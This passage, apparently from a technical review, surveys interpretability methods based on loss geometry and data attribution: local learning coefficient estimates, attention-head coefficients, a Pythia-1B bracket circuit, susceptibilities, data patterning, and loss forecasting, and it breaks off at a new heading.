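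This resembles what happens in Saxe and colleagues' deep linear network, which learns one mode after another. But gradient training, unlike Bayesian learning, follows a single path from a single starting point. The Bayesian posterior can also move to a distant solution that gradient descent never reaches, and n in the formula is the number of examples, not training steps. Kwok and colleagues found that changing one weight at the start of training can lead a network to a different solution, and the free-energy formula doesn't describe such effects.

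*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) acknowledges that Bayesian learning is the best-understood method for models of this kind. Some evidence suggests that gradient training is related to Bayesian learning. In small autoencoders, *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) found rapid switches between ways of encoding the data under both, and the estimated λ changed suddenly at the switches. Hoogland and colleagues use the Bayesian theory as an analogy and say that its general connection to deep learning is not yet understood.

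### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds λ exactly for any polynomial in two variables. For a network with millions of weights, researchers have to estimate it. Lau and colleagues do this by drawing random weight settings near the checkpoint and measuring how much worse they are on average:

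estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the draws − loss at the checkpoint)

Weight settings are drawn with probability proportional to e^(−nβL), which favours low loss. For the loss u² + v², each weight has a variance of 1/(2nβ), so the average excess loss is 1/(nβ). Multiplying this by nβ gives 1, the correct value of λ. More generally, the average excess loss is λ/(nβ) by the volume law.

To produce the draws, they use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Each step is

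w(t+1) = w(t) − (η/2)[nβ∇L + γ(w(t) − w*)] + noise

where ∇L comes from a small batch, the noise has variance η for each weight, and w* is the checkpoint.

The factor β is an inverse temperature, so a larger β keeps the draws closer to the bottom of the valley. With a large dataset, the value suggested by theory, β = 1/log n, makes the gradient term so strong that the sampler needs tiny steps. Hoogland and colleagues replaced n with the batch size m, which makes the multiplier m/log m, or about 22 when m = 100.

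The other setting, γ, controls localisation, the pull back towards the checkpoint. Without it, the draws could wander into a different solution. But localisation also affects the answer. If the loss is exactly quadratic with curvatures μ, the estimate is

½ Σ nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

Every curved direction should add 1/2 to λ, however steep it is, but the amount it adds to the estimate depends on its curvature. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100, a direction with a curvature of 10 adds 0.495 to the estimate, one with a curvature of 0.1 adds 0.25, and one with a curvature of 0.001 adds only 0.005.

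Choosing the settings takes trial and error. The estimate can diverge if the step size is too large, and the sampler stays close to where it started if the step size is too small. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* reports that a badly chosen step size let the sampler move to a solution with lower loss. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) varied the step size by a factor of 300 across five experiments to keep the estimates stable. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* notes that no theorem guarantees that the sampler converges, and that it is hard to tell whether it has without known values of λ.

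The definition also assumes that the checkpoint is at a minimum, which is rarely true during training. If the sampler reaches weights with lower loss than the checkpoint, the estimate can be negative. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training when localisation was strong enough, but they consider why this works an open problem.

### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of two small transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million weights and two layers containing only attention heads. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned linear regression in context, predicting an output from examples in its input. The researchers smoothed each curve of estimated λ, marked a boundary wherever it levelled off, and looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure between the boundaries.

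| Stage of the language model | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 900 | Predictions came to match the frequencies of token pairs |
| 2 | 900 to 6,500 | The model began to use token positions and learned common three- and four-token sequences |
| 3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| 4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
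| 5 | After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The language model's loss curve shows no clear boundaries between these stages, but the regression model's clearly shows two of its four. The regression model first learned to ignore its examples and predict zero, then learned to use them. Over the next two stages, from 40,000 to 320,000 steps, the estimated λ fell sharply while the model kept improving on typical inputs and got worse on unusually large ones. Many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero, so its output no longer depended on many other weights. Hoogland and colleagues think this explains part of the fall in λ.

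Two ordinary measures of curvature, the largest curvature and the sum of all the curvatures, revealed only one of the four boundaries between stages in the regression model. Five runs of the language model, each with a different seed, all showed the first four stages, and five runs of the regression model showed all five stages. However, the boundaries depend on the amount of smoothing, the spacing of the checkpoints and the use of a logarithmic time axis.

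Unlike the progress measures for grokking, this method can detect a change before anyone knows what the network is learning. Identifying what changed still takes separate work, and in the language model the researchers already knew to look for induction heads. With a handful of stages and many candidate measures, some matches by chance would be unsurprising. Hoogland and colleagues did not change λ to see whether the structure changed too, and they left the question of cause to future work.

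The falls in λ are hard to explain with the theory, because the phase transitions in the free-energy formula raise λ. A fall in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but nobody has fully explained the stages where λ falls.

### Coefficients for single attention heads

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimate λ for a single attention head by holding all other weights fixed. Unlike a coefficient for the whole model, this can show which part is changing. They can also measure the loss on different data, such as computer code, to see how strongly those data constrain the head.

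They applied this refined coefficient to the same two-layer language model. The heads' coefficient curves looked alike early in training and then separated. When an algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the heads' functions: attending to the previous token, attending to the current token, induction, and predicting common sequences of three or four tokens. The last group is less distinctive because it contains every head that did not fit elsewhere. Second-layer heads with high coefficients tended to have memorised more sequences, while those with low coefficients followed simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets.

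The model's two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients at the end of training. On code, however, one had a much higher coefficient, which suggested that it had specialised in patterns common in code. Wang and colleagues checked this by removing each head and seeing which predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher coefficient, these involved more punctuation and special characters.

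Wang and colleagues also used the refined coefficients to find a previously unknown circuit. They measured each head's coefficient on text generated by a one-layer model. Such text contains only simple patterns. From the third stage, this coefficient fell for some first-layer heads, although these heads had seemed to predict simple sequences throughout. They suspected that the heads had stopped storing simple sequences and had begun passing information to the second layer.

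To test this, they took a second-layer head that matches brackets and replaced the information it received from those first-layer heads with an average. This raised the loss on nested brackets, and the increase began at the point in training that their explanation predicted. By the end of training, the effect on brackets that were not nested was small. The geometry had led them to a mechanism that nobody had described, and the intervention supported it. The evidence comes from a model with 3 million weights, and they trust the estimated order of the heads' coefficients more than the values.

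### A known circuit in a billion-weight model

Researchers have since estimated λ, and related quantities called susceptibilities, in much larger models, but they had no separately identified mechanism to compare the estimates with. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, made this comparison in Pythia-1B. Each of the model's 16 layers has eight attention heads and one MLP (a block of neurons), and Ji and colleagues measured all 144 of these components at all 154 public checkpoints.

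The task was to close nested brackets. After "( [ ] {", for instance, the next closing bracket must be "}". At the end of training, the model's top prediction was the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its other top predictions were opening brackets, which were usually also allowed. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

They identified the circuit by interventions alone, without using any geometry. It has 26 components, which they assigned to five stages:

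1. The first layer's MLP and eight heads encode the current bracket.
2. Five MLPs and three heads in the next five layers update a record of the open brackets.
3. Five heads in later layers read which type of bracket has to close next.
4. The MLP in layer 11 converts this type into a closing bracket.
5. The last three MLPs adjust the final prediction.

The record of open brackets occupied 24 directions in the activations. Removing those directions from the outputs of the second-stage components cut accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random sets of 24 directions left it at about 58 to 63%. This is strong evidence that the model uses the record.

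To measure the geometry, Ji and colleagues changed one component's weights at random and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the originals. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. With this divergence as the loss, every checkpoint is exactly at a minimum, which avoids the problem of applying λ in the middle of training. The matrix of second derivatives of this loss is the Fisher information. Half the sum of its curvatures, which they call the Fisher trace, gives the average effect of a small random change to the component's weights.

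They compared this with the component's causal effect, measured as the KL divergence after setting the component's output to zero. If the geometry of the loss reveals mechanisms, the two should change at the same times.

### A trend shared by the whole model

For each component, Ji and colleagues calculated the change in the Fisher trace and the change in the causal effect between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints. They then computed a partial rank correlation between the two series, which measures how similarly they are ordered after removing the variation predictable from changes in the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. A value of 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The median correlation over the 144 components was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of them.

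But when they replaced each component's causal effect with the median effect over all components, the correlation was still 0.50. So the result mostly means that components become more sensitive at the times when removing components in general does more damage. When they used the causal effect of a randomly chosen other component instead, the correlation was 0.26. Some of the association was specific to the individual component, since for 82% of components it was stronger than the associations with these substitutes. But the correlation was 0.56 for the 26 circuit components and 0.49 for the other 118, so it barely distinguished the circuit from the rest of the model.

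The components share a trend because each one's geometry depends on the whole network. The same change in a component's output has a larger effect if later layers respond to it more strongly. To measure this dependence, the researchers built hybrid models with some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one. For 33 components, they attributed 44% of the change in the Fisher trace mainly to later layers, 35% to earlier ones and 21% to the component's own weights. A rise in a component's Fisher trace is therefore poor evidence that the component itself has learned something.

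### What curvature already explains

Near a trained network, the estimate of λ consists of a part determined by the Fisher information and a correction for how the loss departs from a quadratic. The correction was typically 0.03% of the total at a temperature where the estimate had begun to count constrained directions. For random changes of about 2.5% of a weight's typical size, the average loss matched the quadratic prediction to within 0.04%. Directions in which the loss rises slowly, like u⁴, make λ differ from a count based on curvature, but they had almost no effect on the estimate.

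The count of constrained directions also grew about fourfold with each tenfold increase in the inverse temperature, as flatter directions entered the count. The estimates therefore gave no single value of λ for any component.

The table shows how changes in three geometric quantities correlate with changes in causal effect. The direction count is the estimate of λ at a high inverse temperature. Output sensitivity is the curvature of the loss as the component's output is scaled slightly up or down. The correlations for these two quantities also exclude what the Fisher trace predicts.

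| Quantity | Component's own effect | Median effect in the model | Own effect, circuit only | Own effect, other components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Direction count | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Output sensitivity | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The direction count is the closest of the three to λ, and it is specific to each component, but it hardly tracks the causal effects of the circuit components. Ji and colleagues explain that these components grow in importance by having larger effects along directions that the data already constrain, which raises the Fisher trace but not the count. For example, suppose a component's output is sθ, where θ is a weight with a trained value of 1 and s is a fixed nonzero number. If the loss is half the squared change in output, λ is 1/2 for any s, but setting θ to zero raises the loss by s²/2, which can be very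 small or very large.

Output sensitivity tracks each component's effect almost perfectly, and the Fisher trace adds almost nothing once we account for it. This is less surprising, because shrinking a component's output slightly is a small version of removing it. Unlike removal, though, measuring sensitivity doesn't require choosing a replacement for the component's output, which is a practical advantage.

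Measuring the loss geometry of each component separately misses components that can replace each other, as does removing them one at a time. The sum of the Fisher traces of the eight first-layer heads followed the sum of the effects of removing each head alone, with a correlation of 0.71 between changes, but its correlation with the effect of removing all eight together was only 0.03.

### When the sampler leaves the trained model

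These measurements did not use the usual sampler, SGLD, because in Pythia-1B it moved too far from the checkpoint. With standard settings, the noise moved a typical weight by about three times the weight's own size in 160 steps. None of the 48 test chains stayed where the model's predictions were nearly unchanged. Nearly all the estimates were negative, because the sampler had in effect fine-tuned the model on the test strings and found weights with lower loss.

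Weaker settings, which Ji and colleagues had used to measure every component and the whole model, failed differently. At the final checkpoint, the sampled versions of the whole model had an average loss of 10.56 on closing brackets, compared with 1.38 for the trained model and about 10.8 for guessing uniformly from the vocabulary. If the sampled models are always about equally bad, the estimate is roughly a constant minus the model's ordinary loss. The estimates for the whole model did follow the loss in this way, with a correlation of about 0.99 across the checkpoints, so their curve would show "stages" whenever the loss did.

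Strengthening the localisation did not solve the problem, because keeping the weights close required a pull about 7,000 times the standard one, and at that strength the loss barely affected the draws. The researchers instead drew random changes to the weights directly and kept only those that left the predictions almost the same. To cover high inverse temperatures, they calculated the quadratic part of the estimate from the Fisher information.

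Ji and colleagues did not test the small transformers, so this does not overturn the stages found in them. In the regression model, λ fell during two stages while performance on typical inputs improved, so the λ curve cannot be a constant minus the loss. But studies of large models need to report how far the sampler moved the weights and how much worse it made the predictions.

### Whether geometry reveals mechanisms

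At the final checkpoint, the estimate of λ ranked the 144 components in roughly the same order as their causal effects (correlation 0.64). This supports the claim that components which matter for a task tend to be more tightly constrained by it. However, the Fisher trace ranked the components almost identically to the λ estimate (correlation 0.997), so ordinary curvature would have been enough to produce this ranking.

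On brackets in natural text, the correlation between the estimate and the causal effects fell from 0.64 to 0.16. That test had only 177 closing brackets, and nobody had identified the circuit on such text. The result also depends on how one scales the random changes. The main experiment scaled them to the typical size of the weights in each matrix. With changes of the same absolute size everywhere, the correlations were 0.86 on the artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. Because the measure depends this much on an arbitrary choice of scale, it cannot yet serve as an independent check on a circuit.

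The evidence that the geometry of the loss can help researchers find mechanisms therefore still comes mainly from small models, where Wang and colleagues used it to find a circuit that they could test by intervention. In Pythia-1B, the estimates would not have identified the 26 circuit components or shown when each took on its role, and first-order effects of curvature accounted for most of what the estimates did show.

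Bracket matching may also be a hard case, because Pythia-1B learns it gradually and only in part, so there is no abrupt change to detect. The model's induction heads would be an easier case, because they form within a short period around step 1,000. If their local geometry changed before that of the other components, that would be evidence that the method can locate a mechanism as it forms in a model of this size.

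## How changes in the training data change internal structure

Researchers can tell when an induction head forms by watching its attention pattern, but this doesn't show which training examples were responsible or what the network would have learned from different ones. They could find out directly by changing the data and training again, but there are far too many possible changes to try. They therefore estimate the effect of a change from a network they already have, and retrain only to check the most interesting estimates.

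### Tracing an attention head to its training examples

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, applied influence functions to single components inside a model instead of its output. They replaced the loss on a test example with a probe f, a score for how well the component does its job. They also computed the gradients and the curvature for the component's own weights only. The influence of a training example z is then

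I(z) = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where L(z) is the loss on that example and H is the curvature matrix, which they approximated with EK-FAC. Suppose the component has two weights, H is the identity matrix, ∇f is (2, 1) and ∇L(z) is (−1, 0). Training on z raises the first weight, which raises f, and the influence is 2. A positive score means that giving the example more weight should strengthen the component.

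The probe for induction heads used sequences containing repeated blocks of random tokens. It measured how much the head's output raised the logit of the token that had followed the current token's previous occurrence. The probe for previous-token heads measured their average attention to the preceding token. A probe that measured only an induction head's attention, not its copying, picked out less effective training examples.

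The researchers trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights, saving checkpoints often. They scored every sequence in a window around the time each head formed, which for induction heads meant 0.8 to 1.2 million sequences per model. Then they repeated that part of training, either ignoring the gradients from roughly the highest-scoring 10% of sequences (deletion) or inserting extra copies of those sequences (duplication).

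Deleting the sequences with the highest influence scores delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same to an equal number of random sequences had little effect. A harder test compared the top sequences with others that were similar in source and entropy and contained the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens. Duplicating these matched sequences helped less, so the influence scores capture something that a simple search for repetition would miss.

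Many of the top sequences were XML, LaTeX, code or database records with long repeated passages, and one consisted of "Aczg" over and over. Kim and colleagues found that gradients follow the format of an answer, but this matters less here because an induction head continues repeated text regardless of its meaning. Sequences chosen for one induction head also strengthened the other induction heads, but had only about a tenth as much influence on most heads of other types.

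### Data that change the pace

The models in the deletion and duplication runs eventually reached similar induction scores. The score rose even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the sequences in the window. The top sequences therefore affected how fast the heads formed, but the heads could form from the rest of the data alone.

Influential sequences were spread evenly across the window, and those from earlier or later steps worked about as well when moved to the period of fastest growth, so the heads did not form abruptly because of an unusual batch. This fits Singh and colleagues' account, in which the parts of the circuit improve gradually but have little effect on the loss until they can work together.

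Chen, Luo and Pan also made new training data. They gave the 2,000 most influential sequences from the smallest model to the language model DeepSeek-V3, which extracted about 900 patterns and wrote programs to generate more text with each pattern. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction score at the end of the window in all four models.

| Model | Normal training | With synthetic text |
|---|---|---|
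| 14 million weights | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31 million | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70 million | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160 million | 0.508 | 0.558 |

For the largest model, text based on its own influential sequences raised the score only to 0.521. A small model may therefore be a good way to find useful data for a larger one, though this is a single comparison. The additions did not noticeably affect general language modelling or factual recall. In the smallest model, synthetic text worked better than real influential sequences in amounts up to 50,000, but worse at 100,000, perhaps because it had too few distinct patterns.

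In-context learning, measured as the fall in loss from early to late tokens, rose and fell with the induction scores in these experiments. Chen, Luo and Pan call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. It is better evidence than a correlation across checkpoints, but deleting repetitive text could also have slowed other mechanisms that use earlier context. The experiments also did not test learning a task from a few examples. Yin and Steinhardt found function-vector heads more important for that kind of learning in larger models.

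The influence scores cover only direct effects on a head's own weights. Text that improves a previous-token head also helps the induction head that depends on it, but the induction head's influence score omits this indirect effect. In the 160-million-weight model, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 in an intervention while other heads grew stronger, so an intervention aimed at one head can shift its function to others. The researchers also traced heads in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights, using 80 and 384 GPU-hours respectively, but did not retrain those models to check the results.

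The method also requires choosing a component and a probe in advance. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) instead traces a behaviour through a learned policy over sparse-autoencoder features, so nobody needs to know the circuit beforehand.

### Measuring the response to a change in the mixture

Susceptibilities start from the mixture of data instead of a single example. Suppose a share h of the training data comes from a new kind of text. The loss becomes

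L_h = (1 − h)L + hL′

where L is the loss on the original data and L′ the loss on the new text. Let φ be a quantity that depends on the weights, and ⟨φ⟩ its average over the posterior near a checkpoint, the same distribution that researchers sample to estimate the LLC. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average responds to the new text:

χ = (1/nβ) d⟨φ⟩/dh, at h = 0

As before, n is the number of examples and β the inverse temperature.

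This definition seems to require a new posterior for every mixture. But the posterior probability of a weight setting is proportional to e^(−nβL_h), apart from a factor that does not depend on h. Differentiating the average, with φ itself held fixed, gives

χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

The covariance is over weight settings drawn from the original posterior, so estimating it requires no retraining. If weight settings with a high φ also tend to predict the new text well, adding that text to the training data makes those settings more probable, and the average of φ rises.

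The two definitions agree for a model with one weight, w. Let L = ½w², L′ = ½(w − 1)² and φ = w. The posterior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(nβ). Since L′ − L = ½ − w, its covariance with w is −1/(nβ), so χ is 1/(nβ). The average of w should therefore rise at a rate of 1 as h increases. The loss on the mixture is lowest at w = h, which gives the same rate.

When the loss is close to quadratic and φ is close to linear, the formula for d⟨φ⟩/dh reduces to the one for influence functions, −∇φᵀH⁻¹∇L′. *Structural Inference* (2025), which introduced susceptibilities, defines φ as the excess loss when only one component's weights vary. The gradient of this φ is zero at a minimum, so the influence-function formula gives zero, and the response depends on how the new text changes the shape of the loss valley. The average of this φ, multiplied by nβ, is the component's LLC. A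 positive susceptibility therefore means that more of the new text would constrain the component more tightly.

The new text can be as small as one token in its context. The responses of every component to that token form a list of numbers called the token's susceptibility vector. In a transformer with 3 million weights, these vectors distinguished the heads of the induction circuit from the other heads.

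### Grouping tokens by the response they cause

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, computed susceptibility vectors for 780,000 tokens in context, using 32 components of Pythia-14M. They compare the method to inferring a molecule's structure from the frequencies of light it absorbs. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, and the model has learned the pattern, they should produce similar responses. If the model has not learned a pattern, tokens that differ only in that pattern should also produce similar responses.

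They connected each token to its 45 nearest neighbours and looked for groups with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a group's connections that lead outside it. They found 510 clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication and asterisks used for emphasis in formatted text were in different clusters. Different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, could share a cluster. A language model labelled the clusters and the researchers checked the labels. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples.

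Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a sparse-autoencoder feature from Pythia-70M. Gordon and colleagues counted a match if the feature was unusually active on the cluster's tokens compared with the surrounding text in at least 80% of the examples tested. The matched features were usually active on fewer than 5% of examples from other clusters, so they were not active everywhere.

The agreement is informative because one method uses activations and the other uses responses to changes in the weights. It is less informative for clusters that consist mostly of one token, since autoencoders find many single-token features even in random networks. The features also came from a larger model than the clusters. A cluster without a match may still be real, because the clustering assigns each token to at most one cluster, while several features can be active on the same token.

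As a control, the researchers replaced the posterior with random noise of equal size in every direction. This produced 288 clusters, which were smaller on average, contained less varied tokens, and no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. The shape of the loss therefore adds information, although a good deal of structure appears without it.

Larger models yielded fewer clusters, down to 249 at 1.4 billion weights, but in these models the groups found in Pythia-14M were still much more coherent than random sets of tokens. Gordon and colleagues suggest that the number falls because sampling is harder in larger models and distances between longer vectors are noisier. Sampling is a particular concern because Ji and colleagues found that, in Pythia-1B, the standard sampler moved away from the trained model entirely.

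### A gridworld agent

*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to an agent that learns from reward, a mouse that looks for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The researchers changed how often an episode began from each position, rather than changing a mixture of text. They used regret, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best possible, in place of the loss.

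In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. Training had three phases. The agent first moved up or left at random, ignoring the cheese. It then learned to head for the corner, taking a route through the cheese when possible. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese.

During the first phase, two small groups of starting positions stood out in the susceptibilities. In one, the mouse was on the top row and the cheese was just below the corner. In the other, the mouse was in the left column and the cheese was just to the right of the corner. The researchers suspected that these positions helped the agent reach the third phase, so they retrained it without them. As a control, they removed the mirror-image positions near the opposite corner.

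| Training positions | Runs | In phase 3 by step 5,000 | In phase 3 by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 105 | 35.2% | 91.4% |
| Mirror-image positions removed | 100 | 37.0% | 89.0% |
| Highlighted positions removed | 100 | 18.0% | 67.0% |

When the agent's policy ignored its surroundings, the susceptibilities had already picked out positions that mattered for a later change. These positions helped but were not essential, because two-thirds of the runs succeeded without them.

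In another experiment, the mouse and cheese could start anywhere, and the agent learned to approach the cheese equally well from every side. The susceptibilities still distinguished one or two of the four main directions from the rest in 79% of runs. Which directions they distinguished depended mostly on the random starting weights. When the researchers drew 30% of episodes from positions with the mouse directly to the right of the cheese, the susceptibilities distinguished that direction alone in 77 of 100 runs, compared with about 15% under uniform training.

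To check that the difference was real, Elliott and colleagues altered the agent's activations until it stopped walking towards the cheese. In the later layers, the directions that stood out in the susceptibilities usually took a larger change to disrupt. But the susceptibilities did not capture the whole difference. In agents trained with the cheese in the corner half the time, right and down were harder to disrupt than left and up, even in runs where they had not stood out in the susceptibilities. The difference in susceptibilities also shrank late in training without a matching fall in the difference in how hard the directions were to disrupt.

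### Working backwards from structure to data

If susceptibilities predict how data change structure, one can also use them to choose data that would produce a desired structure. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call this the dual of interpretability. They collect the measured quantities in a vector μ and the changes to the data mixture in a vector dh. Ignoring the constant nβ, the predicted response is

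dμ = χ dh

where χ is now a matrix with a row for each quantity and a column for each kind of data. To produce a chosen dμ, they calculate

dh = χ⁺ dμ

Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. It gives the smallest change in the data that produces the target, or that comes as close as possible if no change produces it exactly.

The singular value decomposition, which Saxe and colleagues used to split a learning task into modes, also shows which structural changes are easy to produce. Each mode of χ pairs a change in the data with a change in structure, and its singular value is the size of the structural change per unit change in the data. If χ has two modes with singular values 2 and 0.5, a unit change in structure requires a data change of size 1/2 = 0.5 along the first mode and 1/0.5 = 2 along the second.

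Weak modes are also more sensitive to measurement error. If the singular values are estimated as 2 and 0.5 but are actually 1.9 and 0.4, the calculated data changes produce 95% of the intended effect along the strong mode but only 80% along the weak one. If a singular value is zero, reweighting the available data has no first-order effect on that mode, and the pseudoinverse leaves it out. The formula can also give impossible results, such as a negative proportion of one kind of data in the mixture.

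### Speeding up and delaying the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried this on the two-layer transformer with 3 million weights. The second-strongest mode of its susceptibility matrix paired repeated sequences with the induction circuit. The target lay along this one mode, so they only had to rescale the loss on tokens that loaded strongly on it. They multiplied this loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models in each condition.

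With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With 2 or 4, they formed earlier and had higher scores. The unmodified models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a multiplier of 4 often had three. In contrast, the deletions by Chen, Luo and Pan changed how quickly the heads formed but left their final scores similar. A likely reason for the difference is that ignoring the relevant tokens throughout training removes much more of the useful signal than dropping a tenth of the sequences in one window.

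The effect was in the predicted direction, which is unsurprising given what induction heads do. Removing repeated sequences by hand might also have worked, but the experiment did not include that comparison. The experiment's contribution was to use susceptibilities to identify the right tokens without a hand-written definition of repetition, although researchers still had to recognise which mode corresponded to the circuit.

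As a side effect, all the reweighted models had a higher loss on the original data than the unmodified model, and ignoring the repeated sequences raised it the most. That change also affected the model's responses to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words. The mode measures the balance between the induction circuit and the rest of the model, so it is not purely about induction.

### Choosing between two algorithms

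The second experiment addresses a harder problem, in which two algorithms both fit the training data perfectly. The task was to decide whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested. A model can check the nesting properly, or it can just count whether there are as many opening as closing parentheses. The two rules disagree on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers in the wrong order. The researchers excluded these strings from the training data and used them as a test, on which the nesting rule scores near 1 and the counting rule near 0.

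When two solutions have the same loss, the free-energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for data that would raise the LLC of the unwanted solution relative to the other. They measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training strings in 30 models, and compared the three models with the best test scores to the three with the worst. For each string, they took the difference between its effects on the two solutions. Under simplifying assumptions, the pseudoinverse gives changes to the data proportional to this difference.

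Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, and should make the nesting rule more complex. "Almost equal" strings have two more parentheses of one kind than the other, and for much of their length, closing parentheses tend to outnumber the opening ones so far. These strings should make the counting rule more complex. The researchers generated more of each kind of string, replaced some of the incorrect strings in the training data with them, and trained 100 new models on each dataset.

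| Training data | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | Rose for nesting, barely changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | Fell for both, and much more for nesting | 0.497 |

All 100 models trained with almost-nested strings learned to count, even though both rules give the same answer for every string in the new dataset. With almost-equal strings, more models learned the nesting rule, as intended. The strings were supposed to do this by raising the LLC of the counting rule, but they lowered the LLC of both rules instead.

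One can also explain both results without the LLC. In an almost-nested string, the parentheses are in a valid order until the last two characters, so checking the order of the earlier ones adds little beyond counting them. In an almost-equal string, the totals are close but there are often too many closing parentheses early on, so checking the order is useful. Even if this explanation is right, the susceptibilities were useful for finding the strings.

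### Limits of a linear prediction

Wang and Murfet suggest that the LLC may have fallen unexpectedly because they changed the data too much for a linear approximation. To make room for the new strings, they removed about 37% of the incorrect strings from one dataset and 67% from the other. A susceptibility is a derivative at the original mixture, so it need not predict the effects of such large changes. In the language model, multipliers of 2 and 4 mainly made the response to repeated sequences grow earlier, and its final size was only slightly larger than normal. A derivative calculated at one checkpoint does not predict that change in timing either.

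The method also assumes that training responds to new data as the posterior does. The retraining experiments support this assumption for the direction of some effects. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that susceptibilities also don't show whether a response is reproducible. They are averages over samples near one checkpoint, so they don't measure how much the result would vary if training were continued from that checkpoint several times.

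Collecting the susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because the computation needed for training grows faster than the computation needed to measure a checkpoint. They also propose training a second model to predict the susceptibilities. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the method to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It calculates a susceptibility for each pair of preferred and rejected answers, with the aim of reducing bias.

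In both experiments, Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in trained models that already contained the structure they wanted to promote or suppress. They chose the new data once and used it from the start of the next run. To build a structure that no existing model has, or to correct a run in progress, researchers would have to measure susceptibilities before the structure was complete and update the data during training. Wang and Murfet leave this version of patterning to future work.

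## Using internal measurements to forecast and steer training

Researchers can measure a network before a training run to forecast the result, during the run to get warning of problems, or afterwards to explain what happened. Most of the measurements in the earlier sections explain past runs, because researchers chose them after studying the finished network. Patterning also uses finished models, but to choose the data for the next run. A laboratory that wants to avoid training a harmful model needs a forecast or a warning, because an explanation comes only after the model has been trained.

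### Forecasting the loss

The most reliable forecasts of training need no measurement of a network's internals. They come from scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the final losses of small runs and extended to larger ones. One common form is

L(C) = E + A C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, and A and α are fitted constants. Suppose runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation end with losses of 2.70, 2.50 and 2.34. The curve through these points has E = 1.70, and each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the rest of the loss by 0.8. The forecast for 1,000 units is therefore 1.70 + 0.51 = 2.21.

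This forecast reveals little about any single ability, because the loss is an average over all tokens. If one token in 10,000 answers an arithmetic problem, and the loss on those tokens falls by 3, the average falls by only 0.0003. A forecast accurate to two decimal places would be just as accurate if the model never learned arithmetic. Test scores can also rise steeply while per-token predictions improve gradually. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right 90% of the time, it gets the whole answer right 35% of the time. Raising per-token accuracy to 99% raises whole-answer accuracy to 90%.

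Scaling laws usually describe pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, can change a model's abilities without affecting its pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast a model's strength at the end of pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage.

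### When the training recipe changes

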